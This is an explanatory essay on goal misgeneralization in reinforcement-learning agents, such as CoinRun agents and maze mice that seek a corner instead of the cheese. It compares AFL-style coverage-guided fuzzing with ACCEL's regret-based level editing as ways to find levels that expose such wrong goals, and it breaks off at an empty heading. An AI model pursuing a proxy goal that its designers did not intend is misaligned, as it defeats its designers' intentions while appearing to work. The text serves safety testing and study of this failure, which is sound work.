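# Coverage-guided fuzzing and the search for environments that reveal an AI's misgeneralized goal

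## Misgeneralized goals and fuzz testing: the background

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, finds faults in software by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Finding a misgeneralized goal and finding a bug are similar search problems, because a wrong goal may show only in a few unusual environments, much as a bug may do harm only when the program receives an unusual input.

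For example, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated mouse in mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. A program generated the mazes at random, but in nearly all of them the cheese was in the top-left corner. A mouse trained this way runs to the corner and collects its reward, but it may have learned to reach either the cheese or the corner. Both goals lead it along the same path when the cheese is in the corner, so testing which one it learned requires a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

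### Goals, proxies and two kinds of failure

A *level* is one fully specified environment, such as a maze with the positions of its walls, cheese and starting square all fixed. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the total discounted reward the agent collects in a run. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

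The *true goal* is the reward function the designers intend the agent to pursue, here +1 for reaching the cheese. A *proxy goal* is a different reward function that rewards nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some new levels, here +1 for reaching the corner. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent stays capable in new levels but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. This can happen even when the designers' reward is correct, as it was here, since the mouse earned reward only for reaching the cheese.

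The same ambiguity arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might learn to predict correctness, or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and their predictions differ only on adversarial code that would fool the engineer.

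An agent can also fail in a new level because it can no longer act competently there, which is different from competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles to follow it. It lost reward throughout, although it could observe the losses, and earned less than it would have by standing still.

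Shah and colleagues therefore include ability in their definition. The agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but behave consistently with some other goal. They count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform well, compared with learning from scratch, though they call this test provisional. Their definition concerns behaviour and does not require the model to have any internal representation of a goal, which makes it easier to test for the failure from outside.

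*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of what is rewarding. Improving the first model would normally reduce failures of ability. But if the second is biased, the same improvement could make the outcome worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

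### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first empirical demonstrations of the problem in deep reinforcement learning. Its best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. At test time, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

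"Run to the end" is only a guess at what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which favours "move right". The critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chose the agent's actions.

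They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some fraction of the training levels. With just 2% of levels changed in this way, the agents' pursuit of the coin in the test levels improved greatly, and more randomization helped further. (Even with no random coins at all, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would have, so the original failure was not total.)

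This fix was easy in CoinRun because the researchers had set up the failure themselves and knew which object to move. In general, it is hard to guess which proxy an agent will learn. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

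Brown and Young's study is also better evidence that such preferences are orderly. They trained 108 agents, some in one stage and some in two, to seek objects of particular shapes and colours. They then tested each agent on every pairing of 24 objects, a total of 276 environments. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object to some of the agent's choices. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, even though nothing in training had fixed those choices. Goals learned in the first stage often persisted after a second stage of training on a different object, so a designer who looks only at the latest training task may misjudge the agent's goal.

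Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition of the failure. They compare two possible sources of an agent's path, a goal-seeking policy and an arbitrary policy with no goal. If the first explains the path better and the agent's reward is low, they call the case goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the comparison correctly distinguished a policy that walked to the goal's old position from one that got stuck. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. The definition also describes a failure after it has happened, whereas someone searching for failures also needs to know which levels could produce one.

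### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues supply that piece. In words, a level is *distinguishing* if some behaviour that is best for the proxy goal is clearly worse for the true goal. In symbols, let R be the true goal and P the proxy goal, and let Vᴿ(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ when R supplies the rewards, with Vᴾ defined likewise. Fix a margin C ≥ 0. The level θ is C-distinguishing if there is a policy π for which both of these hold:

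Vᴾ(π; θ) = max Vᴾ(π′; θ)

Vᴿ(π; θ) < max Vᴿ(π′; θ) − C

where each maximum runs over all policies π′. The first line requires π to be optimal for the proxy. The second requires it to fall short of the best possible true return by more than C. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for P is also optimal for R. With C = 0 every level falls into one class or the other. With a larger C some levels fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there costs something, but not more than C.

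The two goals play different roles in this definition. Suppose the cheese in a maze lies on the only shortest route to the corner, and eating it does not end the run. Every policy that is best for reaching the corner also reaches the cheese as early as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing. Yet a mouse could eat the cheese and stop there, achieving the true goal perfectly but never reaching the corner, which is the proxy. The definition ignores this possibility because its purpose is to find levels where training would penalize pursuit of the proxy, and training on this level would not.

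The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", and the "possibly" matters for testing because a misgeneralized agent can still behave correctly in such a level. Suppose the imaginary maze had two equally short routes to the corner, only one of which passed the cheese. The level would be distinguishing because some policy that is optimal for reaching the corner misses the cheese. But a corner-seeking mouse that happened to take the other route would eat the cheese on its way and look well trained. One successful run in a distinguishing level is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the right goal.

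The definition also explains why ordinary training can leave the fault in place. If all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal for the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Real training only gets within some distance ε of the best average return, so if α ≤ ε, it can produce a policy that always pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this, and they also show that such a policy can fall short by more than βC when distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels after training. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on what the learning algorithm tends to learn.

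In the experiments, the proportion of distinguishing levels, α, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Each agent trained on levels sampled at random in those proportions and was then tested on distinguishing levels. In the game with the cheese in the corner, agents kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. A maze game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The failing agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and collected plenty of proxy reward, so they failed because of the goal they had learned, not because they lacked ability.

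These thresholds are hard to reconcile with CoinRun's 2%. Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller nonzero share, so their result doesn't establish a threshold even for CoinRun, and there is little reason to expect the same threshold in every game. A few distinguishing levels in the training mix may therefore be enough or may not.

### Fuzz testing

Software testers have long dealt with rare but important inputs. In the 1950s, programmers fed their machines punched cards from the trash to see what would break. The name "fuzz" came later. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, describes how Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin–Madison logged in to his office computer from home during a thunderstorm in 1988. Noise on the telephone line inserted garbage characters into his commands. He expected the garbage characters but was surprised that they crashed so many standard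 programs, so he made the problem a project for his graduate class.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reported writing a generator of random characters and running its output through 88 utility programs on several versions of UNIX. On each version they could crash or hang between a quarter and a third of the programs they tried. They deliberately used a coarse standard of correctness, under which a program failed only if it crashed or looped forever. A program could therefore pass even if its output was wrong, and the textbook chapter gives the example of a compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin.

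A second weakness of purely random input is that it seldom gets past the format checks that many programs run first. *Coverage-guided* fuzzing addresses this by making small changes to existing inputs and recording which parts of the program each run executes. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it, even if it broke nothing, and changes it further. The resulting inputs may reach code deeper in the program.

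According to AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, several people were working towards this idea in 2007. Tavis Ormandy used coverage to choose good starting files from a large collection, and Jared DeMott presented a fuzzer that tried to make a single input cover as much code as possible. Google's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL), originally developed by Michal Zalewski, came later and was very influential. Its rule is more modest, as it keeps any input that makes the program do something new. Fuzzing is now routine, and the free service OSS-Fuzz runs it on more than 1,300 open-source projects. However, GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that serious vulnerabilities remain even in projects enrolled for years.

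A few fuzzing terms carry over to agents. A *seed* is a stored input or level from which the search makes new ones. The *corpus* is the collection of seeds, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) calls the seed pool. The *oracle* is the test that decides whether a run counts as a failure. A *coverage signal* is a record of what a run exercised. It takes little compute to collect, and the search uses it to decide which inputs to keep. For ordinary programs the usual signal is code coverage, which *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) defines as a measure of which parts of a program have run during testing.

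Researchers already fuzz reinforcement-learning agents. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of these methods, and the failures it discusses are crashes. An agent with a misgeneralized goal can fail without crashing, like a mouse that runs smoothly to an empty corner.

Random sampling is a poor way to detect that mouse's wrong goal. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, finding the first one takes an average of 100,000 random samples (this is simple arithmetic, not a result from any of these papers), and the mouse may still reach the cheese by luck on that level. The designers may also have to search for these rare levels without knowing which proxy goal the levels would expose.

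## How a fuzzer's loop compares with a level editor's loop

The fuzzer AFL reaches rare inputs by building on ones it found earlier instead of sampling at random. ACCEL, a method for training agents, builds difficult levels in a similar way.

### AFL's loop

AFL needs at least one starting file, such as a small valid image if the program under test reads images. It puts the starting files in a queue, which is its corpus, and then repeats the steps that Google's guide to AFL sets out:

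1. Take the next file from the queue.
2. Trim the file by deleting blocks of data, as long as the program's measured behaviour stays the same.
3. Mutate the trimmed file many times.
4. Run the program on each mutated file and record which jumps it makes between blocks of code.
5. Add the mutated file to the queue if the record contains something new. Save it separately if the program crashes or hangs.

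Trimming helps because programs process small files faster, and because a random change to a small file is more likely to hit a part that matters. The mutations themselves are simple and mostly ignore the file's format. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, AFL first works through the file in order, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and the largest possible integer. It then makes several random changes at once and splices files together. (AFL++ is the community's successor to AFL. It leaves out the orderly first stage by default because that stage is inefficient.)

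To make the record in step 4, AFL adds a few instructions at each branch point when it compiles the program. Each branch point has its own random number. Whenever the program reaches one, the added code does the equivalent of this:

    here = this point's random number
    map[here XOR previous] += 1
    previous = here, shifted right by one bit

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The result depends on both numbers, so each slot in the map counts jumps from one particular point to another. The program and the fuzzer share the map, which takes up 64 kilobytes, with one byte per slot. The fuzzer can read it in microseconds.

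The shift in the last line records direction. Without it, a jump from A to B would land in the same slot as a jump from B to A, because XOR gives the same result in either order. The code Zalewski (2014) posted to AFL's mailing list in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* had no shift, so it did not distinguish the two jumps.

Counting jumps gives more information than listing the blocks that ran. The paths A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E visit the same five blocks but make different jumps. This matters for security because vulnerabilities more often come from an unexpected jump between blocks than from reaching a new block.

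AFL also notes roughly how often each jump occurred, by sorting the counts into eight buckets. Counts of one, two and three each get a bucket of their own, while larger counts share wider ones, such as 4–7 and 32–127, and the last bucket holds everything from 128 up. If a jump that normally happens once happens twice, AFL treats this as new. If a loop runs 48 times instead of 47, it doesn't. (Some academic accounts describe the buckets as powers of two, which is close to AFL's own list but not identical.)

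AFL therefore adds a mutated file to the queue if it produces a jump, or a count bucket for a jump, that no earlier file produced. Suppose AFL has already seen A→B→C→D→E. The path A→B→C→A→E is new because it contains the jumps C→A and A→E. After that, a path that goes round the loop A→B→C three times before continuing to D and E contains no new jumps, and AFL would keep it only because some of the counts have changed. AFL ignores the order of the whole path, which loses information but keeps the queue from filling up with variations on the same loop. For most programs the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files, with only 10–30% added for new jumps and the rest for new counts.

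The map also loses information when two jumps share a slot. About 7% of jumps collide in a program with 10,000 branches, and about 30% in a program with 50,000. The fuzzer may completely miss a new jump that shares a slot with a familiar one, as *MapDensity.md*, a documentation file on the map's size, points out. Code coverage is therefore an imperfect signal even for ordinary programs.

### Why partial progress pays

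*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) models AFL's search and shows where it wastes effort. Its example is a program that reads a four-character password, checks it one character at a time, and crashes only if the input is "bad!". Each character is one byte and can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴ possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion, and blind guessing takes that many tries on average.

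A coverage-guided fuzzer can solve the password one byte at a time. When the first byte is right, the program makes a new jump to check the second, so the fuzzer keeps the file and mutates it further. If the fuzzer is changing the right byte, it needs 256 tries on average to find the correct value. Finding all four bytes this way takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average, whereas a fuzzer that didn't keep partial progress would need 256 × 256 × 256 × 256.

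The figure of 1,024 tries is slightly generous because it assumes that the fuzzer knows which byte to change. Böhme and colleagues assume that each mutation picks one of the four positions at random. The chance of improving the file is then 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024 per try, and the expected total is 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries, about a millionth of what blind guessing needs. This total assumes that the fuzzer moves on to each improved file as soon as it finds one. If it instead spends a fixed 65,536 tries on every file, the total rises to about 262,000. Böhme and colleagues set out to reduce this kind of waste.

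This depends on how the program checks the password. If it compares all four bytes at once, an input with three correct bytes takes the same path as one with none, and the fuzzer is back to 4.3 billion tries. AFL's *laf-intel instrumentation* describes optional compiler passes that split such comparisons into smaller ones, so that partial matches show up in the coverage record.

The advantage also appears in real programs. One test in the AFL++ documentation fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to other files, starting from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct jumps and produced only the first four bytes of one kind of valid input. The full AFL method reached 2,597 jumps in a comparable number of cycles and built an input of that kind with four sections. The gap is large, though the test covers only one program, which AFL's own developer chose.

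A search for misgeneralized goals could gain as much if levels that are halfway to exposing the wrong goal visibly changed the agent's run. If runs on those levels looked the same as runs on ordinary ones, the search couldn't detect partial progress, just as a fuzzer can't when it faces the one-step password check.

### ACCEL's loop

ACCEL belongs to *unsupervised environment design*, a family of training methods in which an automatic "teacher" keeps choosing or building levels for the agent. The teacher often looks for levels with high *regret*, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets:

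Regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Regret is zero if the agent already plays the level perfectly. It is also zero in a maze with no route to the goal, because no policy could earn anything there, so the teacher gains nothing by building impossible mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since applied regret-based training to misgeneralized goals, but ACCEL's original purpose was to make agents more capable.

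Three older methods led up to it. PAIRED trains the teacher by reinforcement learning to build high-regret levels, and estimates regret by comparing the agent's return with a second agent's. Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead of training a teacher, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them again. POET mutates levels, as a fuzzer mutates files, but it evolves a population of agents alongside them, each specialized in its own level.

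Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined PLR's store of high-regret levels with POET's mutations, while training only one agent. In their maze experiments the store, or level buffer, held 4,000 levels. Each round of ACCEL begins with a random choice. In about one round in five, it does the following:

1. Generate a new level.
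2. Run the agent in it without training.
3. Estimate the agent's regret, and store the level if the estimate is high enough.

In the other rounds, it replays and edits a stored level:

1. Pick a level from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret.
2. Run the agent in it and train the agent on the result.
3. Edit the level by making a few random changes, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
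4. Run the agent in the edited level without training.
5. Estimate regret for both versions, and keep each one whose estimate is high enough.

The agent never trains on a level when it first encounters it. The level must first enter the buffer, much as a mutated file must enter AFL's queue before AFL mutates it further. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so slightly edited versions of a good level are worth trying.

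The mazes were 15 × 15 grids. The agent could see only part of its surroundings and earned more reward the sooner it reached the goal. The generator supplied only empty rooms, so every wall came from an edit. Even so, the levels soon had more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods. The score did not directly reward this complexity.

Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents on twelve kinds of unfamiliar maze, with five training runs per method and 100 attempts per maze. ACCEL's agents had an average success rate of 90%, against 71% for PLR, 62% for training on random levels and 39% for PAIRED. The researchers had used three of the twelve to choose ACCEL's settings, so those three were not an independent test. In mazes of 51 × 51 squares, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and PLR 25%. At 101 × 101 squares every method did badly, and ACCEL's success rate was only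 8%.

Another comparison is closer to AFL's test against blind fuzzing. The researchers replaced the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones and trained for half as long. The average success rate was 58% without editing and 79% with it. Building on earlier finds helped here too, by making the agent better at finding its way. But the experiment had no proxy goal, so it couldn't show whether editing helps to reveal one.

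### Matching the parts

Parker-Holder and colleagues credit POET and other evolutionary methods for the idea of mutating levels. They do not mention fuzzing, so the comparison in this table is not theirs.

| Part of the loop | AFL | ACCEL in mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file | A level: walls, goal and starting square |
| Mutation | Bit flips, arithmetic, deletions, insertions, splices | Adding or removing walls, moving the goal |
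| Run | One execution of the program | The agent's attempt at the level |
| Signal for keeping an input | A new jump or a new hit-count bucket | High estimated regret |
| Corpus | A queue that grows with each new find | A buffer of at most 4,000 levels |
| Oracle | A crash or a hang | None; regret measures how badly the agent does |

The first three rows match well. The last three differ in ways that matter for finding a misgeneralized goal.

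### Regret is not novelty

AFL tests every run separately for failure and novelty, and most files in its queue passed only the novelty test. ACCEL has only the regret estimate, so it keeps levels where the agent is already doing badly.

Google's guide describes an AFL mode called "crash exploration" that works more like ACCEL's loop. The fuzzer starts from an input that already crashes the program and rejects any mutation that stops the crash. This mode is useful for studying a fault, but someone has to find the fault first. ACCEL is less restrictive because regret comes in degrees, so a level with moderate regret can lead to one with more. But where regret is zero, ACCEL has nothing to guide its search.

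Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze, and each edit moves the cheese by one square. The first edit takes the cheese out of the corner but leaves it on the mouse's route. The mouse eats it on the way, as early as any policy could, so its regret is zero and ACCEL has no reason to keep the level. A second edit could move the cheese off the route and expose the wrong goal. A search that kept the first level because the cheese was in a new place would be one edit away from the discovery. (ACCEL's actual maze edits can move the goal much further in one step, so this particular gap would be easy to cross. The difficulty grows with the number of edits that must come together before the agent loses any reward.)

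Choosing levels by regret can also fill the buffer with closely related levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues observed this in a small grid world with lava. They compared a buffer of 4,000 levels, with no new random levels added, to a buffer of 10,000 in which 10% of sampling went to new ones. In the smaller buffer, more of the top levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the agent did worse on test levels. The set-ups differed both in buffer size and in whether new levels were added, so it's unclear which difference mattered. The researchers suggest that larger design spaces may need some way of encouraging diversity. POET already does this with a novelty bonus, which makes it more like AFL in this respect.

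### A moving target

A program doesn't change while AFL tests it. Once AFL has recorded a jump, that jump no longer counts as new for the rest of the search, and a file that crashes the program will normally crash it again. ACCEL's agent learns between levels, so the levels' regret scores go out of date. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested versions of the agent from four stages of training. All four could solve the maze at generation 27, though by the researchers' score the earliest version still had the most to learn from it. Only the two most recent versions did well on the maze at generation 63.

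This is why ACCEL estimates regret again each time it replays a level. It also means that a level can reveal a failure and then drop out of the buffer once the agent has learned to handle it. That is a success for training, but it leaves no list of the failures found along the way. ACCEL's main product is a better agent, while AFL's is a list of failures, in the form of saved files that crash the program.

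The difference in purpose shows in the mathematics. If ACCEL's training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the teacher can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent's policy solves

min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π; θ) ]

In words, the agent's worst regret in any level is as small as possible. An audit, by contrast, tests a finished policy to find out how it fails. With π fixed, only the inner part remains, a search for the level θ where that policy does worst. Without its training step, ACCEL's loop would be this kind of search, and learning would no longer make its scores out of date. Training and auditing are still related, because a programmer who fixes a bug and restarts the fuzzer does in separate stages what ACCEL does continuously.

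Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that regret-based training can stall when the agent reaches its lowest achievable worst-case regret. From then on, the teacher offers only levels where regret cannot fall any further, even if the agent could still improve on other levels. An audit that simply looked for the highest regret could get stuck on the same levels. In some of them, the agent may fail because it cannot see enough of the maze to choose well, which is no evidence that it has the wrong goal.

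### Random and slow runs

AFL depends on a program doing the same thing each time it reads the same file. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes a "stability" score that measures this consistency, and most programs score 100%. When the score is too low, the fuzzer cannot distinguish the effect of a mutation from the program's own variation, and it may keep files that did nothing new.

Many trained policies choose their actions partly at random, so an agent may take different routes through the same maze on different runs. An unusual route after an edit could be due to the edit or to chance. Fixing the random numbers would make the runs repeatable, but it would test only one of the ways the policy might behave in that level. Running each level many times avoids this limitation but takes longer.

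Speed is already a limit in ordinary fuzzing. AFL++ recommends more than 500 runs per second, and even then most jobs take days or weeks. A single run in one of ACCEL's training mazes can last 250 steps, and the agent's neural network has to choose an action at each step. Even if a tester could complete 500 runs per second, repeating each maze 100 times, as Parker-Holder and colleagues did in their final tests, would limit the search to five mazes per second. If one maze in 100,000 were distinguishing, random sampling would take about five and a half hours on average to find the first, and simulators slower than a small maze would take proportionately longer.

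## What counts as a failure when the fault is a goal

A search that reaches a distinguishing level still needs an oracle to detect that the agent has failed there. For the most part, AFL can rely on the operating system, which reports when a program crashes. A mouse that runs smoothly to an empty corner triggers no such report.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common form of oracle for policies, a function that takes the record of one run and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. This works for collisions, which show up in a single run, but less well for goals. A mouse that ends one run in the top-left corner might have the corner as its goal, or it might have got lost on the way to the cheese.

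### Crashes and low returns

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, built a fuzzer for decision-making agents and defined a "crash" separately for each environment. A simulated car crashes if it hits a vehicle or a building, and a two-legged walker crashes if its head touches the ground. They chose severe outcomes because strange actions often do no harm. In simulated drives of 100 frames, they forced a driving agent to steer hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. Interfering with one frame per run caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and even when they interfered with half the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision.

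Some starting positions make a crash unavoidable, so a crash doesn't prove that the agent was at fault. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if an optimal policy could have avoided it from the same start. They try to set up each run so that such a policy could avoid crashing. The car starts at rest, and the simulator keeps other vehicles from causing a collision, so the car can always avoid one by staying put. The walker gets flat ground for its first 20 frames and a flat stretch between obstacles.

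"Solvable" here means only that the agent can avoid a crash. A car that never moved would pass every test, so this oracle excludes starts where a crash is unavoidable but reveals little about the agent's goal.

Kang and colleagues use a broader definition of failure in their comparison of fuzzers. In the driving simulator CARLA, a run also fails if the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a run fails only if the car doesn't reach the top in time. An oracle like this would count it as a failure when the mouse ends up in the empty corner.

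Checking that such a task is possible is harder. Each CARLA input has 66 numbers, and Kang and colleagues considered it impractical to verify every combination directly. Instead, they counted a failure only if an independently trained "validation policy" succeeded on the same input. For each environment, they picked the policy that failed least often under random testing. The validation policies failed on 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random inputs in the three environments, compared with 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% for the agents under test.

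If the validation policy succeeds, the task was possible, but it can also fail at possible tasks, so the check discards some real faults. With misgeneralized goals it could discard nearly all of them. Suppose the validation policy is a second mouse trained in the same mazes, with the cheese almost always in the corner. It may learn to seek the corner too. Both mice would then miss the cheese whenever it was off their route, and the check would reject the levels the search was meant to find. A tester would need a validation policy trained differently, or a planner that works out a route directly.

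Some validity check is essential, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues modified PLR and ACCEL to keep the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In the game with the cheese in the corner, for most of the training mixes they tried, about 80% of the levels in the buffer soon had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The trained agents did badly everywhere, even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place, probably because they seldom got any reward to learn from.

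Excluding impossible levels doesn't rule out low returns caused by a lack of skill. A mouse that can't find its way through a solvable maze also gets a low return, whatever its goal.

### Regret under the true goal

Regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's own. It is zero in impossible levels, so using it requires no separate validity check. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, the mouse receives 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run. If the shortest route takes d steps, the best return is γᵈ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues set to 0.999.

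Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away, so the best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that takes 40 steps has a regret of about 0.02, while a mouse that never arrives has a regret of 0.98. Regret therefore distinguishes a slow mouse from one that misses the cheese. But it is the same 0.98 for a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there as for a mouse that is stuck behind a wall.

One advantage of regret is that its formula doesn't include the proxy goal, so nobody has to guess what that goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems that show how much this helps. The first, described earlier, is about average return. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, training that gets only within ε of the best average may produce a policy that always pursues the proxy, if the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε. For example, let α be 0.001 and ε be 0.01, and suppose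 that after training every level is distinguishing, with a margin C of 0.9. The policy loses at most 0.001 on average during training, which is too little for the training method to rule it out, but it loses more than 0.9 afterwards.

The second theorem concerns training that minimizes worst-case regret. It doesn't require returns to lie between 0 and 1. Its main premise is that training produces a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. The conclusion is that the policy's average return is within ε of the best on any mix of levels from the same space, however rare the distinguishing ones were at the start. The proof takes three steps:

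1. The policy's average regret on the levels after training can't exceed its worst-case regret.
2. Its worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest achievable.
3. The lowest achievable is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in can play each one optimally.

The theorems differ because an average multiplies each loss by how often it occurs, while a maximum ignores frequency. In the numerical example, the corner-seeking policy has a worst-case regret above 0.9, so training that gets within 0.01 of the minimum worst-case regret can't produce it. Such training could still produce a policy that pursues the proxy if doing so never caused a regret above ε in any level.

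Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. If a policy is within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels, its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Anyone who wants protection against all such shifts is therefore looking for a minimax-regret policy, whatever training method they use.

### What the second theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on whether the search can reach levels that distinguish the intended goal from the misgeneralized one. If every maze the search could build had the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse would have no regret in any of them, and the guarantee would not extend to other mazes.

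The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In richer environments, designers are most likely to have overlooked something in rare situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong there. If the reward is wrong, regret measures the agent against the wrong standard.

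The theorem also assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels exactly and that the agent can see the whole level. If the adversary's levels fall short of the worst by up to δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and training can stall in the way Beukman and colleagues describe. For example, if the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.4, training could fail to correct a wrong goal that causes a regret of 0.3 in other levels.

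### Estimating the best possible return

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways to estimate regret. Their *max-latest* estimator, which works in any environment, takes the highest return that any run has achieved in the level during training and subtracts the current policy's average return. Their *oracle-latest* estimator instead subtracts that average from the true maximum, which a graph algorithm computes from the maze.

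The choice mattered most in Keys and Chests, a game in which the mouse uses each key it collects to open a chest and earns reward only for opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it could use.

With the oracle-latest estimator, ACCEL avoided misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. With max-latest in Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on randomly sampled levels. The adversary also picked out distinguishing levels no more often than random sampling would have.

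Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this by how seldom an agent stumbles on a high return when chests are scarce. If no run has ever done well in a level, max-latest treats poor performance there as nearly the best possible. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

| | 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 keys, 10 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Best return seen so far | 1.0 | 2.9 |
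| Current average return | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Max-latest estimate of regret | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True regret | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The adversary would choose the second level, although the first has five times the regret. This bias appears to have affected ACCEL more than PLR. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the difference to ACCEL's greater flexibility, and one plausible mechanism is that its edits make more copies of levels that score highly on the estimate.

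The estimate errs mainly by being too low, because it can miss a fault when nobody has seen a good run in that level yet. A high estimate is still fairly good evidence of a fault, since some earlier run did better in the same level.

Max-latest could be useless for auditing a finished agent. If the policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, and the maze contains no randomness, every run in a level is identical. The best return the policy has achieved then equals its latest return, so the estimated regret is zero even where the mouse misses the cheese. (This follows from the formula; Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the estimator only in training.) The tester needs a best return from a source other than the agent's own runs.

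A program can calculate the maximum return exactly in a small game. For the cheese task, it only has to find the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, the researchers' program evaluated 21,600 possible collection orders per level, which was feasible because no level allowed the mouse to open more than three chests. For environments too complicated for an exact calculation, the researchers suggest training a second policy to estimate the maximum, as PAIRED does, or using a value network's predictions.

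### Return under the proxy goal

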